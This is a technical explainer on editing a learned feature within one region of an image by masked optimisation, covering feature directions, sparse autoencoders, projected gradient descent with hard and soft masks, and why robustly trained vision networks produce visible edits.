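# Editing a learned feature in one region of an image by masked optimisation

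## What it means to change one learned feature in one part of an image

Researchers can study a neural network that processes images by editing a learned feature in one region of an image. For example, a researcher might take a photograph of a brown horse in a field, mark the horse's flank, find the part of the network's internal computation that tracks stripes, and alter the picture until that signal is much stronger on the flank. If the edit works, the flank has stripes, and the head, legs and grass look unchanged. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, built a paint tool on this idea and used it to add features such as grass and sky to selected regions of photographs. The stripes' appearance comes from the network's training, not from the researcher's drawing, so the edited picture is evidence of what the network learned.

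### The grid inside the network

A vision network computes its answer in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and together they make up the network's representation of the image at that layer.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its activations roughly preserve the image's layout. The activations form a grid, and each cell, or patch, holds a vector of numbers. *Wise-SrNet* (2021), a paper on how classifiers handle position, uses the example of a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each patch. If the image is 224 pixels square, a common size, each patch corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and an animal's flank measuring 100 by 60 pixels covers about six patches. The 2,048 slots in each vector are called channels. If the network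 has a channel for stripes, that channel holds a measurement of stripes at each of the 49 patches.

A patch's activation depends on far more than its own block of pixels. Its receptive field is the whole area of the input that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the width r of that area for a simple stack of layers:

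r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the width of the filter in layer l, and s_l is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Each layer widens the field by k_l − 1 positions, and the strides of the earlier layers determine how many pixels each position spans. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph. The activation at the flank therefore depends partly on the grass and the sky, though less than on the flank, because pixels near the centre of the field affect it through more paths.

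Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the picture into patches and let all of them exchange information through self-attention. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured how far this spreads the evidence about an object. Karjauv applied a classifier's last step to each patch separately and checked whether the correct class ranked first anywhere outside the object's bounding box. With two transformers, it did in about 90% of images. When Karjauv blanked out the object, the figure fell to between 36% and 38%, so a good deal of the evidence in the background had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure fell from 34.5% to 28.7%. In a transformer, an activation at a patch of grass may therefore carry a lot of information about the horse.

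Many classifiers discard the grid just before they answer. They use global average pooling, which replaces the N patch vectors a_1, …, a_N with their mean:

ā = (1/N) Σ_p a_p

With 49 patches, a rise of 1 in the pooled stripes number could come from a rise of 49 at one patch or a rise of 1 at every patch. A striped flank and a striped sky can therefore give the same pooled number. Because a target for that number doesn't specify where the stripes should go, the researcher has to specify the location with a mask.

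Location information is still present one step earlier, before the network averages over patches. When the last step is linear, the score for a class equals the average of the scores that the same step gives at each patch, and Karjauv used this to predict classes at each patch in the grid. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the best of five networks classified 23.3% of whole images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one patch for 56.9% of images. Requiring only one correct patch out of dozens is lenient, but the gap suggests that averaging hides local evidence that the network has already computed.

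### Features as directions

"The stripes signal" needs an exact meaning. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a feature is a vector v in the space of a layer's activations, and its activation for an image x is

f_v(x) = f_l(x) · v

where f_l(x) is the representation at layer l and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The same rule works at a single patch p, as a_p · v. The vector v is the feature direction, and researchers choose it in several ways.

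The simplest direction has a 1 in one slot and 0 everywhere else, so it picks out a single coordinate. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the whole channel. For the horse, the neuron would be the stripes measurement at one patch of the flank, and the channel would be that measurement at every position. A single coordinate can have more than one meaning. One that Olah and colleagues examined responded to cats, foxes and cars, so it is hard to guess what raising it would paint on a horse. Any other direction in the same space can also be used. In their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single coordinates do. Sums can also work. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic.

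A researcher who already has a concept in mind can learn its direction from examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran photographs of striped things and random photographs through a network, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The stripes direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They computed how fast the "zebra" score rises for a tiny step along that direction, and counted the share of zebra photographs in which it rises. Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even two random sets, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only directions that gave consistent results. They found that stripes influenced the zebra score, and *FastCAV* (2025), which finds such directions with less computation, reports the same influence.

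*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three weaknesses of these directions. A direction at one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect at another, it may be entangled with other concepts, and it may depend on position. Dependence on position is a particular problem for a local edit. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one long vector before training, so their v has separate entries for each patch. If most of the example photographs had stripes in the middle, the direction could work well there and badly in a corner.

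Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without a list of concepts. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form, with a for the activation at one patch:

z = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

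The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result, z, is a long vector of mostly zeros, and each entry is the activation of one SAE feature. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the original activation as â. Training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty on the entries of z that keeps z sparse. In one of the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained, z has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as a. One of this SAE's features tracks blue feathers.

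Unlike a single coordinate, which has one direction, an SAE feature has two. A row of W_enc reads the feature from an activation, and a column of W_dec adds it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, describes the encoder as detecting features and the decoder as generating them. The two vectors can point in different directions, so adding stripes to an activation requires the decoder vector.

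Many transformers also keep one extra vector for the image as a whole, and researchers train SAEs on that vector too. Its features don't correspond to any particular location in the image. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit these features indirectly, by tracing each one back to the patch features that influence it.

### Why not just ask for a zebra?

Raising the network's score for "zebra" would be simpler, but it could add more than stripes. The class score is a weighted sum of all the pooled coordinates, so increasing any feature with a positive weight raises it. Those features will include stripes, and may include a stiff mane or dry grass if the training photographs of zebras had those in common.

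Santurkar and colleagues turned horses into zebras by this method, using a network they had trained only to tell the two apart. With a differently trained version, raising the horse score on a picture of a zebra did not produce a plausible horse, and the network appeared to associate "horse" with "blue sky". For their paint tool, they raised one coordinate of the representation instead of the class score.

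Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warn that an image optimised for one unit can also activate other units in the same layer, sometimes more strongly than the target. An image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. When Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) added stripes to photographs in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, they stopped as soon as the chosen coordinate was larger than every other coordinate, which left most of the original picture intact.

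### Two places to make the edit

One can change the pixels. The network stays fixed, and the computer works out how the feature's activation would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction, and repeats:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂f_v(x_t)/∂x_t

The step size ε is small, and in masked optimisation a mask confines the changes to the flank. How visible the result is depends heavily on the network. Robust networks, which are trained to resist small worst-case changes to the pixels, produce much more visible results than ordinary ones.

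The other place is inside the network. Here one runs the image through to some layer, adds the feature direction to the activations at the chosen patches, and lets the computation continue:

a′_p = a_p + α · m_p · v

The mask value m_p is 1 at patches on the flank and 0 elsewhere, and α is the edit strength, with negative values weakening the feature. Gu and colleagues scale the step by the feature's own activation, adding (γ − 1) · z_p · w at each chosen patch p, where z_p is the feature's activation and w is its decoder direction. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen the feature. They add only this difference to the original activation, because the SAE's reconstruction is never exact and using it would introduce errors into the edit.

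A recognition network does not output an image, so Gu and colleagues attach a separate decoder that turns patch activations back into one. Image generators already output images, so they don't need a separate decoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) adds SAE decoder directions inside a diffusion model, only at patches within the outline of an object, and leaves all other patches at that layer unchanged.

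A hard mask on the pixels keeps the picture outside the flank identical, but the feature's activation may rise through invisible changes. Adding a direction to the activations changes the representation by a known amount at known patches, but later layers mix the patches, so the grass in the finished picture may change too.

### What counts as success

An edit must change the chosen feature in a way that a person can see and understand, and it must change nothing else.

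The first demand is easy to meet on its own. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs and adjusted one until an ordinary network gave it nearly the same representation as the other, though it looked hardly any different. *Feature Accentuation* describes how the other two demands conflict when researchers optimise real photographs on ordinary networks. Unconstrained optimisation spreads unnatural patterns over the entire image, but a constraint that holds the image close to the original prevents any perceptible change.

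The third demand, that nothing else change, cannot be met completely. Receptive fields overlap, so new stripes on the flank will alter activations at neighbouring patches even if every pixel there stays the same. Checking this demand requires first specifying what should stay fixed, such as the pixels outside the mask or the other features inside it.

### Edits as tests of what a feature stands for

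The usual way to interpret a feature is to collect the images that activate it most, which shows what the feature correlates with. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. A heat map of the important pixels helps in that case, but not when two properties occupy the same pixels. Gu and colleagues found pairs of SAE features that were active on nearly the same images and the same patches. Strengthening and weakening each feature showed that one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

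An edit can also test how a feature affects the network's prediction, without generating an image. Stevens and colleagues weakened the "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay, and the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch of a beach scene, the network relabelled the sand as earth or water and left the other labels mostly unchanged. These are well-chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report a success rate across many features.

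Gu and colleagues measured the benefit of edited images by giving a language model evidence about a feature and asking which of two similar photographs activated it more. They tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. On a dataset of North American birds, with features from the vision network DINOv3, the model answered 66.3% of questions correctly when given only the most-activating photographs, and adding edited images raised this to 68.2%. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, a broader collection of everyday categories, adding edited images to the most-activating photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Edited images seem to help most where the features are subtle, and even there the measured gain is about two points.

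## Masked optimisation of the pixels, step by step

A researcher who edits pixels needs a way to score candidate images, so that a computer can search for a good one. For their paint tool, Santurkar and colleagues used this score, or objective:

x_I = argmax_x′ [ R(x′)_f − λ ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ ]

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is a candidate, and "argmax" means that x_I is the candidate that gives the largest value in the brackets. Each image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers. R(x′) is the network's representation of the candidate at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, and the subscript f denotes one coordinate, such as the one for stripes. To edit along any other feature direction v, the researcher replaces R(x′)_f with f_v(x′).

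The second term is a penalty for outside change. The difference x − x′ holds the change in every pixel. The mask m is 1 on the horse's flank and 0 elsewhere, so 1 − m is 0 on the flank and 1 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, which removes the flank from the list of changes and keeps everything else. The bars measure the length of what remains: square each entry, add up the squares and take the square root. (The formula for painting doesn't specify the type of length, but the paper's formula for filling in damaged pictures has the same penalty and uses this one.)

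The score subtracts λ units of activation for each unit of change outside the region. With λ = 10, a change to the grass of length 0.5 incurs a penalty of 5, so it improves the score only if it raises the stripes activation by more than 5.

### The loop

Because R is a deep network, no formula gives the best image directly. Santurkar and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from an image and repeats four steps:

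1. The computer runs the current image x_t through the network and reads off the score.
2. It works backwards through the layers to find the gradient g_t, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose. Training a network uses the same calculation, but there the weights change, and here only the pixels do.
3. It moves the image a short distance along the gradient.
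4. If the new image lies outside the set of allowed images, it moves the image back to that set. This is the projection.

The group's software library, robustness, contains the code for this loop, and its walkthrough, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, prints the main part. Written as one line, with ε for the step size and Π for the projection, the code computes

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + ε · g_t / ‖g_t‖ )

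Dividing the gradient by its own length makes every step equally long, whether the stripes activation responds strongly to the pixels or hardly at all, so the researcher can use one step size for many images. But the steps don't get shorter near the best image, so the loop may step past it and back. By default, the robustness library therefore returns the best image from the whole run instead of the last one.

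If the total change from the original is longer than some radius ρ, the projection shrinks it to length ρ. The projection then clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. The loop ends after a fixed number of steps, unless the researcher adds a rule for stopping earlier.

The steps have to be short because a gradient describes how the network's output changes only for images very close to the current one. In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, Yu and Gao (2024) explain why this especially affects networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a step. But a large network has a huge number of on-off patterns, each covering a small region of possible images, and even a short step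 can cross into a region with a very different gradient. Yu and Gao gave each unit's on-off state its own variable so that the search could account for switching. This improved results on adversarial attacks, image reconstruction and reinforcement learning, but they did not try it on painting features under a mask.

### Settings

Santurkar and colleagues show the painted images but don't measure how often an edit worked or how much changed outside the mask. They also don't list λ, the step size or the number of steps for this task. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer, in comments published alongside the paper, asked how they obtained the masks and how they knew what each coordinate stood for. The final version defines the representation layer but doesn't describe how they drew the masks.

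Anyone who repeats the experiment therefore has to find the settings by trial, perhaps starting from those for related tasks. To raise a single coordinate without a mask, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of length 1 and set the radius to 1,000. Only the clipping and the number of steps limited this edit, because the radius was too large to have any effect. Two images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 can be at most 388 apart, and 200 steps of length 1 can't move an image more than 200.

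To fill in a missing square 60 pixels wide, Santurkar and colleagues used a radius of 21 and apparently 720 steps of length 0.1 (their table lists 0.1 steps of size 720, so two columns are probably swapped). The radius does matter here, because the steps could otherwise add up to a length of 72. If all the change falls inside the square, a change of length 21 typically alters each pixel value by 0.2, which is easily visible. They give no λ for this task either.

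### Hard masks and soft penalties

The penalty discourages outside change without forbidding it. A hard mask forbids it, by multiplying the gradient by m before the step:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + ε · m ⊙ g_t )

Pixels outside the mask never change, so the penalty is always zero and the researcher doesn't need to choose λ. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask after every step has the same effect, so the hard mask is a projection onto a smaller set of allowed images.

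Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), and the feature's activation is a weighted sum of them with weights (1, −0.5, 2, 0.5). The activation is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.15 = 1.15. Because the sum is linear, its gradient is the list of weights. The mask is (0, 0, 1, 1), so only the last two pixels may change. The table shows one step of size 0.1, without dividing the gradient by its length.

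| | Pixels | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.15 |
| One step, hard mask | (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.35) | 1.575 |
| One step, no mask | (0.3, 0.35, 0.7, 0.35) | 1.70 |

The hard mask loses 0.125 of the possible gain, the part that the first two pixels would have contributed. The loss can be much larger in a real photograph, because a flank of 100 by 60 pixels covers only 12% of the image.

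With a soft penalty, the result depends on whether the penalty squares the length. The squared version comes first here because it is common in optimisation and easy to solve. If d is the change in an outside pixel and w is its weight, the score contains w·d − λd², which is largest at d = w/(2λ). With λ = 5, the outside changes settle at (0.1, −0.05), which happen to be the changes that the first step makes with no mask. The penalty's gradient is zero until an outside pixel changes, so the penalty can't prevent the first step. After that step, its gradient exactly cancels the gradient from the weights.

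A larger λ makes the outside changes smaller but never zero. With λ = 50 they would be (0.01, −0.005), but the loop wouldn't reach those values with a step size of 0.1. At that step size, when λ is above 10, the penalty's correction overshoots by more at every step until the outside pixels hit the limits of 0 and 1. Raising λ to protect the background may therefore damage it unless the step size is also reduced.

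The formula from Santurkar and colleagues uses the unsquared length, which gives λ a threshold. The outside weights are (1, −0.5), and their length is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118. An outside change of length L can raise the activation by at most 1.118 · L, and its penalty is λ · L. If λ is above 1.118, the penalty for any outside change is larger than the gain, so the best image has none. If λ is below 1.118, a change in the right direction gains more than its penalty, and its size is limited only by the allowed pixel values. With λ = 1, the best image has a first pixel of 1 and a second pixel of 0.

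So in this small example, the unsquared penalty can do exactly what a hard mask does if λ is high enough. But in a real network the gradient changes at every step, so a λ that is high enough at the start may be too low later. The unsquared length also has a kink at zero change, where it has no gradient, and a loop with fixed steps tends to jump back and forth across the original values instead of settling on them.

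The same NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the paper used a penalty for filling in missing regions but a fixed limit on the change for sharpening low-resolution pictures, and asked whether the switch was deliberate. The paper doesn't explain the switch. A soft penalty could be useful for making an attractive picture, because small changes just outside the mask can hide a seam. For learning what a feature responds to, the hard mask seems better, because it guarantees identical pixels outside the region and removes a setting that would otherwise need tuning for each image.

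It is safer to apply the hard mask to the gradient before dividing the gradient by its length. If the code divides first, the masked step is shorter than intended. For a gradient spread evenly over the photograph, a mask covering 12% of the pixels would leave about a third of the step. If the mask has soft edges, the fractional values slow the change in a pixel but don't limit its total. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 changes at half speed, so after twice as many steps it can have changed as much as one inside the region.

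### Weakening a feature

The simplest way to weaken a feature is to reverse the sign of the first term, so that the loop lowers R(x′)_f, and leave the penalty or mask unchanged. In the four-pixel example with a hard mask, one step lowers the activation from 1.15 to 0.725. Further steps keep lowering it until the pixels reach their limits, which usually weakens the feature more than the researcher wants.

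The alternative is to pull the activation towards a target value t, by minimising

(R(x′)_f − t)²

under the same mask. The gradient now shrinks as the activation approaches the target. With t = 0.5 and the same step size, the activation goes from 1.15 to 0.598 and then to 0.515, and the remaining gap falls to 15% of its size at each step. A sensible target for stripes might be the activation that the network typically gives to plain brown horses.

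Both methods are harder to use than amplification. Strengthening stripes roughly determines what should appear, but many different things could replace stripes when they are weakened, and the objective has no term that favours one of them. The four-pixel example has this problem too. The loop ends with the last two pixels at about (0.19, 0.22), but (0.05, 0.8) and (0, 1) also give an activation of exactly 0.5. The loop reaches the first pair only because it is closest to the starting values. On a zebra's flank, brown hair, white hair, grass and a grey blur might all have low stripes activations.

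Researchers who delete parts of an image to test a classifier have the same problem, and they handle it by stating what they put in place of the deleted parts. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes a family of methods that search for the smallest part of an image that still supports the classifier's answer. These methods compute x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ u, where m marks what to keep and u is the filler, which can be a constant colour, a blurred copy or random noise. The choice of filler changes the test, because the network may react to a grey rectangle as well as to the loss of what it covers.

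A researcher could replace a feature in two stages, first blanking the region and then strengthening the feature that should appear there. Santurkar and colleagues used a similar method to fill in missing squares. They set the square to the image's average colour, then raised the score of the image's true class while penalising changes elsewhere. Some results were plausible but differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong. To remove stripes, a researcher could blank the flank in the same way and then strengthen a feature for brown hair. The optimisation then amplifies a feature instead of suppressing one, but the researcher has to know what should replace the stripes.

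The optimisation can also target the whole representation instead of one coordinate. The robustness walkthrough does this with a loss equal to the distance between R(x′) and another image's representation, divided by the length of that representation. The other image could be a photograph of a plain horse. Its representation specifies far more about the replacement than a single number does, but it also brings in the photograph's background and the horse's pose, to the extent that it records them.

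### Inactive units and opposing evidence

ReLU units add a further difficulty. While a unit's input is negative, a small change to the image leaves its output at zero, so the gradient is zero too. If the stripes unit is inactive at every patch of the photograph, the loop can't start strengthening it. When the aim is to weaken stripes, each patch stops contributing to the gradient once the unit switches off there, and the loop stops when the unit is off at every patch. The picture may still contain stripes too faint to activate the unit.

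robustness has an option called "fake ReLU" for the first of these cases. In the forward pass, the last layer's units behave normally. In the backward pass, the code treats them as if they let everything through, so an inactive unit still has a gradient and the loop can switch it on. The option is less helpful for suppression. With the sign reversed, the loop would keep pushing the unit's input further below zero, although the unit's output had already stopped changing. With a target of zero, the loop would stop as soon as the output reached zero, because the error would then be zero as well.

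Pushing a feature far below zero also produces images that are hard to interpret. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) compared the photographs that most excite a feature in the classifier InceptionV1 with those that most inhibit it. In the first layer, the two kinds look like opposites. For example, if orange above black excites a feature, black above orange inhibits it. In late layers, they found no visible relation between the two. They also showed people six exciting image crops for a feature and asked them to find the most inhibiting crop among nine new ones. People could learn this for the first layer but not for later ones. A strong push against a late "stripes" feature is therefore unlikely to produce anything a person would recognise as the opposite of stripes.

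A low stripes activation after an edit doesn't prove that the stripes have gone, so the researcher has to look at the picture. The optimiser may have kept the stripes and added something that inhibits the feature. Hamblin and colleagues found images with a similar mix when they examined a unit that detects curves. For each image, they multiplied every activation in the preceding layer by its effect on the unit, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately. Some images had large amounts of both. They contained a curve that excited the unit and, in a different place, a curve that inhibited it. An optimiser that has to lower the unit's activation could produce such an image by leaving the first curve alone and adding the second.

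### Adding several features, and when to stop

To add more than one feature, Santurkar and colleagues ran the optimisation several times, in one example adding a duck, then grass, then sky. Each run has its own coordinate f and mask m, and uses the previous result as its starting image x. The penalty in the second run then discourages changes to the duck, provided the duck lies outside the second mask. If the masks overlap, the objective doesn't preserve the first feature in the overlap, and the second may overwrite it.

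Small errors can add up over such a sequence. In each run, a soft penalty measures change outside the edited region from the latest picture, so a background that drifts slightly every time can end up far from the original photograph without ever incurring a large penalty. A setting in the robustness code helps a little by letting the user measure the radius ρ from any chosen image, such as the original photograph, which limits the total change. A hard mask prevents the drift except in regions the researcher has deliberately opened to editing.

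Each run also needs a stopping point. If it stops too early, the feature is hard to see, and if it stops too late, the feature replaces the object it was supposed to decorate. For stripes, Engstrom and colleagues used the heuristic of stopping once the chosen coordinate exceeds all the others. This adapts to the image and needs no absolute target, but it compares coordinates that may have very different typical sizes. A feature that rarely goes above 1 will need an extreme edit to overtake one that often reaches 5. The heuristic also has no obvious counterpart for suppression, which needs a target value instead.

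### The mask limits the pixels, not the measurement

The mask in this objective applies only to pixels, while R(x′)_f is usually still an average over the whole image. If the background contains a real zebra, the stripes activation may be high before the edit, and a high value afterwards would be weak evidence about the flank. The optimiser can also raise the average by changing flank pixels in ways that mostly affect neighbouring patches, whose receptive fields overlap the flank.

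Averaging over all patches makes the rule from Engstrom and colleagues much stricter for a small region. Suppose the largest competing coordinate has a pooled activation of 2, and the flank covers 6 of 49 patches. If the rest of the image has no stripes, the stripes activation on the flank must average more than 2 × 49/6, or about 16, before the loop stops. With a mask over the whole image, the average would only have to exceed 2. A researcher who uses this rule with a small mask is likely to get stripes that are far too strong, or to run out of steps before the rule is met.

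One remedy is to measure the feature only where the edit should appear. In place of the pooled coordinate, the objective can use the average over the patches inside the region:

Σ_p m_p (a_p · v) / Σ_p m_p

Here m_p is again the mask value at patch p. This is a small change in code. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a tutorial, averages one channel of a convolutional network over its whole 32 × 32 grid, and a code comment mentions that averaging over selected positions would affect only part of the image. The author saw little point in this for visualising a channel across a whole picture, but it is more useful for a local edit because the stopping rule or target value then applies only to the flank. The pixel mask is still necessary because patches on the flank also respond to the surrounding grass, so the optimiser could otherwise raise the flank's activation by repainting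 the grass.

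## Why robustly trained networks give visible edits

Masked optimisation on an ordinary network usually raises a feature's activation without adding anything recognisable to the image. When Engstrom and colleagues maximised single coordinates of a standard ResNet-50, the activations rose easily, but the images often looked much like the starting picture. Any visible changes were usually abstract patterns.

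Small changes add up because a picture contains so many numbers. The horse's flank, at 100 by 60 pixels, has 18,000 pixel values. Suppose the activation's gradient is 0.01 or −0.01 for each of them. Moving every value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by 18,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 3.6. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A bold mark 10 pixels square, with changes of 0.5, raises the activation by only 1.5. Gradient steps spread the change over all the pixels, so they produce the faint pattern instead of the mark.

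Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much room networks leave for such patterns. They started from random noise, raised a class score until the network gave that class a probability above 90%, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary:

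d = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the images along the j-th direction. The value of d ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one direction, to the number of pixel values, when the images vary equally in every direction. For photographs of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, d is about 10. For images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For a standard ResNet-50 working with 224-by-224-pixel images, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. These images look like noise to people. The experiment used class scores, but the features used to compute those scores probably have the same weakness.

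### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training photographs:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ L_θ(x, y) ]

The loss L is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct class y of photograph x, and E is the average. Robust training replaces each photograph's loss with the worst loss that a small change δ to the pixels can cause:

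θ* = argmin_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

The training radius r limits the length of δ. For each batch of photographs, training first uses PGD to find changes that raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. On ImageNet, Engstrom et al. and Santurkar et al. both used a radius of 3 and seven PGD steps of length 0.5, so every update needed seven extra gradient calculations. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a photograph 224 pixels square, shifts each pixel value by about two brightness steps, which people don't notice.

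An invented example shows why robust training removes features that people cannot see. Suppose zebra photographs differ from horse photographs in their stripes, a difference of length 30, and in a faint texture, a difference of length 1. Both help predict the class, so ordinary training uses both. In robust training, a change of length 3 can erase the faint texture and replace it with a stronger version of the opposite texture. The texture is then evidence for the wrong class, so training reduces its weight. The same change covers only a tenth of the difference in stripes, so stripes remain useful.

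Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a prior, a constraint on which features the network can learn. If people don't react to certain changes, training the network not to react to them should push it towards features more like those that people use.

The argument implies that a change of length 3 can't change a robust network's answer much, so an optimiser has to make a larger change to produce a large effect. But it doesn't imply that the larger change will look like stripes, and the edits, at lengths of up to 200, go far beyond the training radius. Experiments are needed to determine whether the edits look like anything recognisable.

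### Robust and standard networks compared

Engstrom and colleagues trained robust and standard versions of ResNet-50 and ran the same optimisations on both. Most of their pictures come from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect". They report nearly identical results for the full ImageNet dataset.

Maximising one coordinate of the robust network produced recognisable patterns. A given coordinate produced the same kind of pattern whether the optimisation started from noise or from a photograph, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most. This agreement links the optimised image to something the coordinate detects in real pictures.

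Their second comparison adjusted a source photograph until its representation matched that of an unrelated target. With an ordinary network, this takes hardly any visible change. With the robust network, the result resembled the target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data. They then limited how much the source could change. The robust network's representation of the source came close to that of the target only when the limit was much larger than the training radius. Even under a tight limit, some of the target's visible features began to appear in the source.

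The most relevant result for local editing is the addition of "stripes" and "red limbs" to photographs. The paper shows this only for the robust network, so the evidence that a standard network would fail at the same edit comes from the coordinate experiment. Features from randomly chosen coordinates were also added to randomly chosen photographs, which makes it less likely that the good examples were rare. But the comparison rests on looking at pictures, with no test of whether people could identify the added features and no count of how many coordinates gave a clear result.

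### The price in accuracy and detail

Removing the faint texture from the invented zebra example would also reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered photographs, which the texture helped to classify. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues measured 57.90% accuracy for the robust network and 76.13% for the standard one. When the photographs were attacked with changes of length 3, the robust network still classified 35.16% of them correctly, while the standard network classified 0.13% correctly.

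Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures with an ImageNet network that was only 45% accurate. They found it interesting that its features were still rich enough for generating objects from 1,000 classes. To generate a picture, they started from a blurry random image with the typical colours of a class, then changed it to raise the class score.

Two standard measures of image quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier confidently recognises each generated picture and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures in a network's representation, and lower is better. The table compares the robust classifier on ImageNet with BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

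| | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to how they made the pictures. Changing an image to raise a classifier's score essentially produces an adversarial example (an image optimised to change a network's output), and such images often affect other networks the same way. The separate classifier may therefore be very confident about a picture that people find less convincing. As a GAN, BigGAN is trained directly to produce realistic pictures, which should improve its FID. If this explanation is right, a second classifier's confidence is weak evidence that an edit is visible, even when the edit came from a robust network.

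A smaller training radius might preserve more accuracy. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) used a radius of 0.05, a sixtieth of the usual 3, and called the resulting classifier "quasi-robust". Their method takes one photograph, a mask of an object in it and a second mask with the desired shape or position, then optimises a new picture to fit the second mask. They wanted an accurate classifier because the method raises the score of the predicted class, so a wrong prediction would steer the whole picture towards the wrong class. A wrong prediction matters less when painting stripes, because the researcher chooses the feature directly.

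To choose the radius, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues compared gradients from networks with different amounts of robust training. The standard network's gradients looked noisy. At a radius slightly above zero, the gradients followed edges in the photograph, but at a radius of 5 they followed mainly coarse edges. The standard network also generated broken-up objects, while mildly robust networks generated whole ones and strongly robust networks generated blurry ones with missing details.

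*MAGIC* bases its claim about lost detail on a small number of pictures and doesn't tune the radius further. In its tests, adding the quasi-robust classifier to an earlier method improved FID from 75.90 to 60.99 for pictures of objects but worsened it from 79.14 to 82.11 for scenes. The complete method reached 30.79 for objects and 41.36 for scenes, so much of the improvement came from its other parts, which include a network that compares small areas of the new picture with the original. Those parts also help to keep the picture natural, so *MAGIC* doesn't show that a radius of 0.05 would be enough for plain PGD under a mask. Santurkar and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10 when they doubled the training radius from 0.5 to 1, though images 32 pixels square have little fine detail to lose.

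### Visible features can still be the wrong ones

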